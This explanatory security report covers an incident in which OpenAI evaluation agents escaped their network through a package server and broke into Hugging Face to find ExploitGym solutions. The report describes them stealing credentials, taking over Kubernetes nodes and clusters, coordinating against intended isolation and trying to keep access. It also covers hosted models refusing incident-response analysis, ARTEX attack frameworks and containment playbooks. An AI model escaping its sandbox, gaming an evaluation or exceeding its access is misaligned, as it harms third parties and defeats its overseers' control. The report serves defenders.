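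Defenders can allow for unknown flaws by assuming that any shared server could be compromised. They add an arrow to the server from every account that can contact it, as if the account controlled the server, and recalculate what each account can reach. At OpenAI, the graph would then have shown a path from the sandboxes to the internet through Artifactory from the start. But an alert for growth in reach would not have gone off, because the path already existed when measurement began. A company therefore needs a fixed list of things that must never be connected, such as a sandbox and the internet, and should check the whole graph for those connections.

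A small omission from the inventory can cause a large error. If Larkfield's records omit only the test machine's right to use "updater", the calculated reach of "reports" stays at zero critical systems when the true figure is 40. Passwords in old files, accounts that exist only on one server and forgotten network connections are easy to miss. Login records can help find these gaps. If an account logs in somewhere that the graph shows as out of reach, either the graph is wrong or someone has found a way around the permissions, and both are worth investigating.

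Legitimate changes can also trigger too many alerts. Suppose a large company makes 500 permission changes a day, and 2% of them let an account reach a critical system it couldn't reach before. If each of those raises an alert, staff have ten to review every day, nearly all of them harmless. A reorganisation could produce hundreds at once. The company could reduce the number by having engineers state in each request which systems it should open and for how long, and raising an alert only if the calculated growth in access goes beyond that. To avoid questions, engineers may then ask for more access than they need, so someone still has to challenge broad requests.

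Tracking growth in reach also can't detect an intruder who steals an account with broad permissions and uses only those, because the graph looks the same before and after the theft. Defenders have to detect that intruder from what the account does.

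## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The agents that got out of OpenAI's network through its package server in July 2026 then broke into Hugging Face. They were working on the ExploitGym evaluation and had inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. After the first steps they relied mostly on valid credentials, so Hugging Face had to recognise them by how they used those credentials. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not yet know whose agents they were.

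Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. In an accompanying replay, Hugging Face counts 17,613 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half of those four and a half days. The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

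| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's network and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and taking over machines |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

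These figures count what the agents did, not what Hugging Face could see at the time. Few victims ever get an intruder's logs, but according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), staff found the agents' own logs on the outside base while stopping the intrusion and matched them with the platform's logs.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had worked together (InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026). Hugging Face's own account describes only one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

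### A malicious dataset

The agents first needed a machine on the open internet. On 9 July they found a code-testing service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login, and they took control of the customer's container. The next day, according to OpenAI, an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' message board. Any agent that read the board could then upload files to Hugging Face under those users' names.

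Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets with programs called workers, which follow a configuration supplied by the uploader. The agents first tried to make a worker fetch cloud credentials from an internal web address, but a list of permitted addresses blocked the request. On 11 July they uploaded a dataset whose configuration pointed to files on the worker's disk. The list covered only web addresses, so the worker read and returned the files, which contained its passwords, tokens and source code.

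A second flaw in the same software let the agents run their own code on the worker. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* describes the cycle they used. An agent uploaded a dataset, a worker processed it, and the result appeared in another dataset that the agent controlled. The agent then read the result and used it to choose the next upload. The message board also let one agent continue from another's success.

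Later that day, an agent automated the cycle by installing a small program on the workers. The program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds, ran them, and uploaded their output to the same dataset. OpenAI found that its agents ran code on 41 workers in all.

### From one worker to several clusters

The workers ran in containers on a Kubernetes cluster, whose machines are called nodes. An intruder in one container should control only that container. An intruder who controls a node can read everything on it, and one with cluster administrator rights can control every node. The agents gained these three levels of access in turn on Saturday. The times below come from Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

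| Time (UTC) | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 10:10 | Read the worker's Kubernetes token and start exploring the cluster | |
| 15:51 | Obtain a token that can write to the platform | 5 h 41 min |
| 17:33 | Use stolen temporary cloud credentials from outside | 1 h 42 min |
| 19:53 | Take control of nodes | 2 h 20 min |
| 20:23 | Read one stored secret that holds 136 production keys | 30 min |
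| 21:23 | Join the company's private network with a stolen key | 1 h |
| 22:43 | Use a credential with administrator rights over several clusters | 1 h 20 min |
| Sunday 23:08 | Reach the source code | 24 h 25 min |
| Monday 14:14 | Last recorded action | 15 h 6 min |

Intelliway puts the time from first foothold to control of a node at 4 hours and 53 minutes, which implies that the agents gained the foothold at 15:00 on Saturday. OpenAI says they took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI's 13 hours ended early on Sunday, when the agents created containers in other clusters.

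Several ordinary mistakes made this possible. A cloud machine can get temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. Hugging Face's containers could also reach that address, so the agents got the node's credentials and logged in to the cluster as the node. A storage program had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no policy blocked containers with full access to the host. The agents used that permission to take over nodes. Hatagale counts eleven nodes with footholds that reappeared if someone deleted only the containers. OpenAI confirms that the agents gained full control of at least one node.

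The secret with 136 keys contained the credential of a connector, a service through which staff reach Hugging Face's clusters. The company had mistakenly used one credential for several clusters and put the credential's account in the administrators' group. According to Hatagale, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports that the credential also let them list about 54 clusters, which does not mean they controlled them all.

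This route ran from a worker to a stored secret and from there to the clusters. Defenders could have found it in advance by checking a permission graph against a fixed rule that no worker may reach administrator rights.

The agents also stole a signing key that let them make valid identity tokens whenever they needed to. Revoking the tokens already in use would not have stopped the agents while the key remained valid.

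### The internal network and the source code

On Sunday the agents' temporary machines began joining Hugging Face's private network, each with a random name and a new address. Intelliway and Hatagale report 181 such enrolments over the campaign. (Noze reports that 181 devices were reached, which seems to be a misreading.) A log sorted by device would show 181 new machines that each did very little, but sorting it by credential would show one key, meant for automated software, adding machine after machine. The cloud requests in the marimo case showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

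That evening the agents used another stolen key to get write access to Hugging Face's source code. They downloaded four private repositories and proposed a code change to try to get the company's build system to run it. Intelliway reports that a policy blocked the malicious build script. OpenAI adds that the proposal did start an automatic job, which sent a signal to an outside address. According to both accounts, no malicious change reached Hugging Face's products.

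Other controls also blocked the agents. The credential store refused 84 operations, and a managed database rejected their connections because it accepted only listed sources. Cloud permissions refused every real change they attempted. The agents' caution also helped: Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously. According to Hatagale, it sent every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which checks whether a request would be allowed without carrying it out. An intruder who wanted to destroy data would have tested the cloud permissions much harder.

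The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the evaluation's solutions. Hatagale counts 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total, so a company that watches only for data theft would have had few chances to detect the intrusion. Although the agents had no malicious intent, they put the stolen data at risk by storing it, along with tools, in public repositories. When the security company HiddenLayer checked, anyone could open two of these repositories.

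### Rules that would have fired

Elastic, which sells software for endpoint monitoring and log analysis, matched the stages of the intrusion with detection rules that its customers can already switch on.

| Stage | Log | What Elastic's rules look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agents run code on a worker | Endpoint | A service starts a command line or a download tool |
| They collect secrets | Endpoint | A program searches its settings or credential files for secrets |
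| They explore the cluster | Kubernetes audit | One identity reads many secrets quickly, or an unfamiliar client gets refusals |
| They take over a node | Kubernetes audit | Someone creates a container with full privileges or access to the host's disk |
| They reuse cloud credentials | Cloud audit | One token appears at several addresses, or a machine's role appears on a new network |
| They exchange commands and results | Network | A program contacts a file-sharing service |

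The mapping shows that a company could have detected much of this intrusion with existing kinds of detection. The credential alerts are probably the most useful, because they cover what the intruder has to do whatever tools it builds. Elastic recommends keeping them on even for approved AI agents, and reducing noise elsewhere.

A rule that watches for unexpected programs would still have missed the first theft, because the worker read a file and returned its contents, which is its normal job. The command channel was also hard to identify by destination, because Hugging Face workers have legitimate reasons to contact Hugging Face. Its timing was more unusual. A program that checks one file every five seconds makes 17,280 evenly spaced requests a day, and a baseline of how regularly each worker contacts each dataset might have caught that. The agents' other channels included more than 100 single-use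 addresses at a public service that records web requests, so blocking them one at a time would have achieved little.

Elastic does not claim full coverage. It chose its rules after the attack, worked from public accounts and replayed the intrusion with mock data, so the exercise gives no false positive rate. Without one, a company cannot tell whether its staff would have noticed the right alert. If 2% of Saturday's 7,677 actions had each raised an alert, one analyst spending ten minutes on each of the 154 alerts would have needed almost 26 hours.

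Hatagale proposes a better test, in which a company replays the recorded actions on an instrumented copy of its systems and notes which action first triggers each control's alert. The company also checks whether the same control reacts to an ordinary data-processing job. This would measure detection, but not whether anyone responds to the alerts on a Saturday evening.

### Triage found the attack but paged nobody

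Hugging Face's own detection systems produced signals, some from software that watches running programs and others from its central log system. A language model then triaged them. The company says that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion.

Triage by a language model starts with the many weak alerts that ordinary detection rules and baselines raise. Software groups alerts that may be related, such as those from the same machine or account, and gives each group to the model with the surrounding log entries. The model assesses whether the alerts form one attack and how urgent it is. One of Elastic's products works on the alerts from a single host, and another looks for links across hosts and clusters. The second kind matters more against an intruder like the one at Hugging Face, which used 41 workers and a stream of temporary machines.

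In a sequence like Saturday evening's, a worker starts an unfamiliar program, its service account reads a stored secret, and a new device joins the private network. The first two events could come from an engineer repairing the worker, and the third from a new employee's laptop. A fixed rule would connect the three only if someone had foreseen the sequence. A model with access to the secret's contents might detect that the device joined with a key from it, and report one serious case instead of three minor ones.

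ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that Hugging Face's system connected the signals but misjudged how critical they were, so it did not alert the on-call staff. Hatagale calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". According to Noze, however, the system never connected the signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face says that correlation flagged the compromise, which supports ZenML and Hatagale, though the useful result may have come late.

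The timing made the mistake worse, because two thirds of the recovered actions took place on Saturday and Sunday, and an alert that pages nobody can easily wait until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, but that would not have helped if the system had still rated the signal too low. The company also added critical alerts for particular kinds of behaviour. This is probably the more important change, since a rule that pages someone for a new cluster administrator does not depend on a model's judgement.

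A company could instead page someone for every group of alerts that the model flags as a possible attack. With 20 such groups a week, that would mean about three pages a day, most of them false. That rate may be acceptable for a system that holds administrator keys, but staff would soon ignore pages about test machines.

### How much an earlier response could have prevented

AISI's staff needed up to an hour to isolate their test machines after the alert about Tor traffic. Assuming Hugging Face's staff would also have needed an hour, the timeline allows a rough estimate of the harm the delay caused.

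| First page goes out at | Staff cut access by | Already lost | Still preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00, first code on a worker | 16:00 | The worker's own secrets | Control of nodes and everything after it |
| 19:53, control of nodes | 20:53 | The 136 keys | Entry to the private network, cluster administration, source code |
| 22:43, administration of clusters | 23:43 | Cluster secrets and a place on the private network | Access to the source code a day later |

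The middle row is optimistic, because the agents could have used the 136 keys from outside if staff had cut off only the nodes. Even a late page would have been useful, because the agents' last recorded action came more than 42 hours after they took over the nodes. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* proposes "time to conviction" as the critical measure, which is roughly how long defenders take to become sure that scattered signals are one attack. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that detection limited the damage but came too late to stop the loss, and the times in the table support this.

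Staff traced the intrusion to the software that read dataset configurations, shut that software down and cut off the agents' network access. They then rebuilt the affected clusters and replaced credentials, including those for clusters the agents had not directly accessed. Containers can no longer reach the metadata service, and each cluster now has its own connector credential. If both changes had been made before the intrusion, the agents would have needed another way to pose as a node, and one stolen credential would not have given them access to several clusters.

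### Reconstructing the log

Hugging Face still had to find out what the agents had taken. Reading the 6,280 groups of actions at one minute each would have taken a person about 105 hours. Much of the log was also misleading. *SEC536*, from the security training company SANS, describes records full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware. Elastic lists other oddities, such as agents repeating actions that had already succeeded, perhaps because some of the 700 agents did not know what others had done.

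Hugging Face analyzed the log with its own language model agents. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real effects from irrelevant activity. The company says this took hours rather than the days such work usually takes.

The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they stole, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The analysis model worked out the encoding and found the key, which the agents had left in their own logs, and decryption revealed the rest. If a company had replaced only the credentials from the first search, the intruder could still have used the other three quarters. Replacing credentials widely as a precaution, as Hugging Face did, protects against this kind of undercount.

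### Hosted models refused the work

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading models that run on their providers' servers. The work involved sending the models large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Noze and Hatagale, both drawing on the timeline, name the models as Claude Opus and Fable and report that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

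Hugging Face objected that the attacker was under no such restriction. OpenAI had in fact switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation to measure what the models could do, though Hugging Face did not know this at the time. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models and was sharing its experience with the providers.

Providers cannot easily tell incident responders from attackers, because a request to decode an attacker's program looks much the same whoever sends it. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms, and a provider that accepted this claim from anyone who made it would let such operators back in. Providers could check who the responders are, but would have to do so before an incident, because a company with an intruder in its clusters cannot wait for approval.

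Hugging Face responded by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own machines, which also kept the log, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model in advance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns companies not to assume that their response tools will accept real attack material. A security team can check this in an afternoon by giving its usual model the log of an old incident. A smaller company may not own the hardware for a large model, but it can still find out which of its tools would refuse such material.

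### How Hugging Face learned who the attacker was

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the agents' actions but did not learn from it who was running them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating the alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. It had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

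OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier on Security asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped.

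## A ten-hour ransomware intrusion and the problem of containing it

Hugging Face rebuilt whole clusters to get rid of the agents in its network, and it replaced credentials even where it had no sign that the agents had touched them. A ransomware case from September 2026 helps explain why a response this broad can be necessary. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker whose agents got through an unnamed company's defences in less than ten hours and set up several separate ways to keep access.

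### From a public interface to the cloud keys

A person set the objectives and made the important decisions. The agents ran the tools, read the results and planned the next steps. The attack went roughly as follows:

1. The attacker got in through a programming interface that the company had exposed to the internet, and an agent mapped the internal services behind it.
2. Sub-agents searched the company's code for tokens and passwords that developers had left there.
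3. The attacker used some of these tokens to enter the secrets store and take its master administrative credentials.
4. The attacker ran custom jobs in the build pipeline and extracted keys to the company's cloud.
5. The attacker used the cloud keys to run further work on the company's own AI models.

The attack didn't need a previously unknown flaw. The fifth step left the company with the bill and hid the attacker's requests among its normal AI traffic. Google found a related case from the spring of 2026, when an intruder ran agents from a victim's cloud and stole thousands of credentials belonging to others. CyberInsider notes that the traffic came from the victim's legitimate addresses, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the operation took under six hours. A company in this position has to stop an attack on other organisations as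 well as on itself.

One control, branch protection, stopped the attacker from planting backdoors in the Terraform files that software uses to build the company's cloud infrastructure. This repository setting rejects changes to the main version unless they meet set conditions, such as a colleague's approval. If the backdoors had gone in, the company's software could have reinstalled them each time it applied the files, even after staff had cleaned the cloud account. But branch protection did not stop the pipeline from running the attacker's jobs and exposing the cloud keys.

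Unit 42 does not report how long each stage took, when the company noticed or how it removed the attacker. Ten hours is long compared with the average breakout time of 29 minutes, so a team that responded within an hour of an early alert could have prevented much of the damage.

### What rests on the attacker's word

The attacker told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that the operation used leading AI models and frameworks built for attacks. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate their capabilities, but Unit 42 also has its own evidence, including parallel calls to several AI agents, files the agents used to pass notes to each other, and scripts that it is highly confident a model wrote. This is good evidence that agents did much of the work, but it does not identify the framework or show how often the human attacker stepped in.

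Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks to do the same damage, but does not explain the estimate. The agents were about 34 times as fast if all 336 hours in those two weeks count, or 8 times as fast if only the 80 office hours do. Much of their advantage may come from working without breaks.

The attacker also had an agent leave an 80-page audit of the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses exploited in the attack. The company could use it to decide what to check and repair. But it would be unreliable for finding the remaining footholds, because the attacker chose its contents and language models sometimes invent findings.

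### ARTEX and similar frameworks

The claim about attack frameworks is plausible because by then anyone could download one. A developer using the name Autumn-27 had published ARTEX in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes a planner agent that hands out tasks to worker agents and a shared graph that records their progress, a design much like the one GTG-1002 had built a year earlier.

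According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version remained available. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted it, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Some of these systems probably belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

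Criminals used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. Microsoft says a group aligned with the Chinese government used it to attack ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the group several times gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, although most of its targeting failed.

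The FBI writes that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" the tenants (separate areas within a cloud service) of more than 2,250 customers. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes attempted sign-ins at that many tenants. "Attempted" seems the safer reading, given how often the group failed. A person was still involved, since the records described in Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* are consistent with an operator steering scripted tools.

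Google reported in September that it had not seen attackers use agents to find and exploit unknown flaws from start to finish. In November it described a framework that wrote and launched exploits without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). That framework attacked flaws that already had fixes, so installing those fixes promptly would have stopped it.

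ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that can set off alerts, but the FBI warns that defenders may have little time to act on them. In the activity the FBI examined, endpoint protection blocked attempts to move to the servers that run Active Directory. The agents also listed Windows machines that lacked one common endpoint product, so a few unprotected machines can matter a great deal. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have found security flaws in ARTEX itself, but a company under attack still has to contain the intruder on its own network.

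### Most attempts fail

Incident responders mostly see attacks that worked, because victims call them afterwards. Unit 42 got a rare look at failed attacks when an agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory and exposed its operator's files. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that the Chinese-speaking operator used Hermes to coordinate the work and a DeepSeek model to make decisions. When an attempt failed, the agent searched for other known flaws and went after more valuable ones.

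The operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, about 0.7%, though the true rate may be higher because the team could not check every attempt. Those three yielded only some basic data from the edge of the victims' networks. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said that most of the AI attacks the team sees are not very successful.

Attackers with a low success rate may still break into many systems if each attempt takes little effort. ReversingLabs relays Cisco Talos's findings on UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking criminal group that attacks web servers to steal data and manipulate search results. The group relied on publicly known flaws, some more than ten years old. Its AI wrote a nine-part guide to exploiting them and four scripts to automate the work, and the group built a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack. If three in every 460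 attacks worked, the group would get into roughly 1,100 addresses. That rate comes from a different campaign, so the estimate only illustrates the scale.

Talos calls UAT-10147's methods semi-autonomous. The group had also developed malware that can disable endpoint security software, so a separate alert should trigger when a machine's security software suddenly stops reporting.

### Why removing one foothold at a time fails

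The attacker in the ten-hour intrusion kept access through five kinds of foothold. Unit 42 points out that agents make it easier to maintain and test all five in parallel.

| Foothold | How it keeps access open | How defenders close it |
|---|---|---|
| Login key | Opens a server without a password | Remove the key from every server that accepts it |
| Cloud identity | Provides valid cloud credentials | Disable the identity and end its sessions |
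| Serverless function, a small program that the cloud runs on demand | Runs the intruder's code with the company's permissions | Disable the function and whatever starts it |
| Container restart policy | Starts a container again after it stops | Change the policy, then stop the container |
| Build pipeline | Runs the intruder's job with the pipeline's credentials | Pause all jobs and inspect them |

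An intruder can often use one foothold to restore another. If staff delete a cloud identity, a function with permission to create identities can make a new one. If they delete the function, a pipeline job can install it again. An intruder whose login is refused also learns that defenders have started to respond.

Suppose Larkfield has found all five footholds, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to close each one. An attack agent replaces each foothold within 15 minutes of losing it, as long as at least one other remains open.

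| Minutes since the start | What the analyst has just closed | Still open if the agent replaces nothing | Still open if the agent replaces each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | Login key | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | Cloud identity | 3 | 4 |
| 60 | Function | 2 | 4 |
| 80 | Restart policy | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | Pipeline job | 0 | 4 |

After 100 minutes the analyst has completed the list, but the agent still has four footholds, and the fifth is back at 115 minutes. An automated playbook, a prepared set of actions run by software, might close all five in two minutes, which would leave the agent no foothold from which to replace the others.

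With *n* footholds, *m* minutes of work on each and *r* minutes for the agent to replace one, working through the list succeeds only if

(*n* − 1) × *m* < *r*.

Defenders have to close the last foothold before the attacker restores the first. With five footholds and a replacement time of 15 minutes, an analyst working alone would need to close each in less than 3 minutes 45 seconds. Five analysts working on one foothold each could take 20 minutes and still succeed, provided they finished at nearly the same time. Software makes this easier because Larkfield is unlikely to have five people with the right permissions awake at 3 a.m.

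The playbook also has to find every foothold. If it has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all five only 59% of the time. At 98%, it finds all five 90% of the time. Acting on whole categories is therefore safer, though it interrupts more legitimate work. For example, the playbook could pause every pipeline job and revoke every credential issued since the first sign of the intruder. Unit 42 recommends playbooks that simultaneously revoke credentials, end sessions, freeze pipelines and isolate cloud accounts.

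### Preparing before an attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued advice at the end of November, after responding to many incidents involving such frameworks at government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) also refers defenders to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to recovering from machine-speed intrusions that Google published with Mandiant on 30 October.

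CISA says the frameworks use the same techniques and exploit the same flaws as earlier attackers, only faster and against more targets. Its hardening advice is therefore mostly familiar. The table applies CISA's and Unit 42's advice to the ten-hour intrusion.

| Step in the intrusion | Advice | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through a public interface | CISA: expose fewer systems and fix flaws promptly | Might have prevented the entry |
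| Mapping of internal services | CISA: divide the network into segments | Fewer services within reach |
| Use of tokens found in code | CISA: give each account only the permissions it needs | A stray token might not open the secrets store |
| Changes to infrastructure files | Unit 42: require several reviewers and protect branches | Branch protection did stop the backdoors |
| Use of the company's AI models | Unit 42: limit and log requests, and inventory every key | Less free computing for the attacker, and a usable trace |

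CISA also recommends phishing-resistant login checks and a separate, protected store for logs. It suggests alerts for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, wants companies to go further and limit what attackers can reach to the few functions that staff need, an approach he calls "defensive minimalism". *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the argument that agents can spend effort on forgotten websites and old code that skilled human attackers would have ignored. Small companies can therefore no longer rely on obscurity to avoid close attention.

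Roth also observes that an alert may take seconds to arrive while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. Faster detection would not shorten that decision. CISA recommends naming the people who may carry out containment, and approving and testing their actions in advance. Larkfield could decide before an incident that whoever is on call may pause the build pipeline without asking anyone. CISA also wants teams to practise collecting evidence, which a rushed clean-up can destroy.

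### Predictive shielding in a domain compromise

Containment is hardest in the identity system. In Active Directory, an intruder with administrative rights over a domain (a group of accounts and machines under common control) can change almost any account in it. But turning off the domain controllers, the servers that check logins, would stop everyone from working.

In April 2026 Microsoft described an alternative that it calls predictive shielding, part of its Defender security product. It works in three steps:

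1. Defender detects strong signs that someone is stealing credentials from a machine.
2. It works out which powerful accounts that machine has probably exposed.
3. It restricts those accounts before anyone misuses them.

If an administrator had recently logged in to an infected laptop at Larkfield, Defender could block new logins from the administrator's account even though the account had done nothing unusual. Comparing the account's activity with a baseline would have raised an alert only after the intruder started using the account.

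Microsoft's test case is an attack on a public-sector organisation that began in June 2025. The attacker entered through a web server and within 24 hours copied the directory's credential store from a domain controller. At the time, Defender blocked accounts only after detecting misuse. The attacker switched to other stolen accounts and tried to reset the password of one that Defender had blocked. Weeks later the attacker returned, guessed passwords across the network and got into at least 14 servers.

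Microsoft activated predictive shielding partway through the attack. Defender then also blocked accounts that had been active on the same compromised machines. It blocked at least one account with the highest level of rights before the attacker could use it. The attacker broke into three more web servers to look for new credentials, but further blocks limited each attempt to spread. The campaign stopped on 28 July.

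The attacker already held the whole directory's credentials when the feature activated, so this was a demanding test. But it is a single case from the company that sells the product, and the attacker may have given up for other reasons. The attack lasted weeks and Microsoft does not mention AI agents in it, so it is weak evidence about a ten-hour intrusion. Microsoft also does not report how many legitimate users lost access. Even if the blocking succeeds, the organisation must still replace the key that signs its login tickets and check its permissions for changes the attacker made.

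### False alarms and provoked outages

Automated containment can cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. A false alarm that blocks one employee is a nuisance, but blocking the service account that every dentist's booking depends on stops Larkfield's business.

Whether to act before a person has looked depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is real, and *C* the cost of the outage if it is false. If the alert is real, staff would have had to cut access anyway, so the outage counts as a cost only when it is false. Acting at once is worthwhile when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

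*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose an hour's wait during a real intrusion costs Larkfield $100,000.

| Automatic action | Cost if the alert is false | Smallest *p* that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the build pipeline | $500 | 0.5% |
| Block all administrators | $10,000 | 9% |
| Stop all logins | $50,000 | 33% |

If only 1% of alerts are real, pausing the pipeline is the only one of these actions worth automating, and only while alerts are infrequent. A thousand alerts a day would keep the pipeline constantly paused. The playbook should therefore respond automatically to a few well-tested alerts and leave the rest for triage.

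An attacker can also cause the outage on purpose. Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords, and pranksters have long used this to lock other people out. An automated playbook creates the same problem on a larger scale. A ransomware group profits from disruption, so it benefits even when the victim's own software causes it. The outage could also distract staff while the intruder works elsewhere.

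To reduce this risk, a company can require evidence from inside the network, preferably from two different logs, before the software takes any severe action. Failed logins from the internet should never be enough to block every administrator. The company can also limit how many accounts the software may block in an hour without a person's approval, and keep closely monitored emergency accounts that the software cannot block. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, told ReversingLabs that companies can safely automate some containment, but that actions with serious consequences need set limits and often human judgement.

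### Staged and reversible containment

A false alarm does less harm when the action it triggers is narrow and easy to undo, so the software can act on weaker evidence. Devicebase's *(Preview) Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026) describes a Microsoft feature that isolates only devices involved in an incident, and only for a limited time. An isolated device stays connected to security services, and staff can release it early. Microsoft also shows staff the current status of the automatic actions for each incident, so they can tell a deliberate block from a fault.

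Larkfield might use these stages:

| Stage | Evidence | Action | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One strong signal, such as a service account reading an administrator's password for the first time | End that account's sessions, block new logins and page someone | After 30 minutes, or when staff release it |
| 2 | A related signal in a second log | Pause the pipeline, stop the creation of new credentials and functions, and isolate the machines involved | When the person on call releases it |
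| 3 | A person confirms the intrusion, or nobody answers while an intruder appears to have administrator rights | Revoke all credentials issued since the first trace and isolate the cloud account | Through a planned recovery |

The second stage deals with parallel footholds before defenders have found them all. An agent that loses a cloud identity can't create another while the freeze lasts. Pausing a function instead of deleting it also preserves evidence and makes mistakes easier to correct.

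If nobody looks at the alert within the 30-minute limit, the block expires and the intruder regains access. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts instead keeps the activity paused unless staff can show that the alert was false. Larkfield could apply that rule to a test machine or a single service account, where a long mistaken block would do little harm, and let blocks on essential systems expire unless a second signal arrives.

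A company should test the playbook before relying on it. Larkfield's staff could plant five harmless footholds, run the playbook and measure how many it closes, how long that takes and how much legitimate work it stops. They should also time the recovery, because an action that takes one minute to start but six hours to undo is not reversible in practice.

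## Volt Typhoon, Midnight Blizzard and the detection of slow intruders

A containment playbook starts with an alert, but some intruders trigger very few. The best-documented examples are two state groups. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, kept access to American utilities for years. Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into Microsoft's corporate email after a small number of password guesses. Both groups' operators worked by hand rather than with AI agents, but their intrusions show what defenders would have to look for if an agent moved slowly.

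### Volt Typhoon

The main account of Volt Typhoon is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that CISA issued in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and partners in four other countries. The group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The US agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, so it had little reason to hurry and a strong reason to stay unnoticed.

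Volt Typhoon usually got in through a flaw in a device at the edge of the network, such as a firewall or the VPN gateway that staff connect through from outside. It then looked for an administrator's password, which in one case it found on the firewall itself. With the password, it could log in through the VPN as an employee would.

Once inside a network, the group mostly lived off the land, using remote desktop and Windows' built-in administration tools and rarely installing malware. Endpoint software that looks for malware has little to find, and a company can't simply block the tools because its own administrators need them. Defenders can instead look for evidence in which account ran a tool, on which machine, at what hour, and what it did next.

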